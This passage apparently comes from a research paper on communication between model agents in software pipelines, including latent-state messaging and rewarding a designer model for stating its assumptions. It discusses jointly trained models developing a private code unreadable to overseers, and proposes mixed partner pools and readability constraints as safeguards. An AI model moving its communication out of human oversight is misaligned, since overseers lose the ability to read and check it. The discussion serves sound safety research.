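These notes mostly record lessons from an attempt the model has already seen scored, often with error messages. A designer handing over a new specification has no such feedback. A note can also raise the next score by giving useful tips without stating any assumptions. Finally, the sender and receiver are the same model, so they share the same defaults.

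Other researchers train senders and receivers to exchange internal numerical states instead of written messages. *Learning to Communicate* (2026) does this for a chain that includes a planner, a critic and a solver, and *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) does it for a planner and an actor. Even if these states carried the planner's uncertainty, neither a person nor a reviewer model that hadn't been trained on them could read it.

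The note-writing method could be adapted to reward models for stating their assumptions. A designer model would write a specification and a record of its assumptions, an implementer model would build software from them, and both models would be rewarded based on the software's score. In some tasks, the project's documents would have to make the usual default wrong, because otherwise the designer would lose nothing by leaving its assumptions unstated. The designer would then get a higher reward when its record led the implementer to check the right thing, even if nobody had listed the assumptions in advance.

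If both models are trained at once, they could also develop a private code. West and colleagues raise this possibility for tandem training and suggest using a changing pool of partners and adding constraints to keep the language readable. For a pipeline, that pool should include models from other developers, because they are more likely to fill a gap differently, which gives the designer a reason to mention it.
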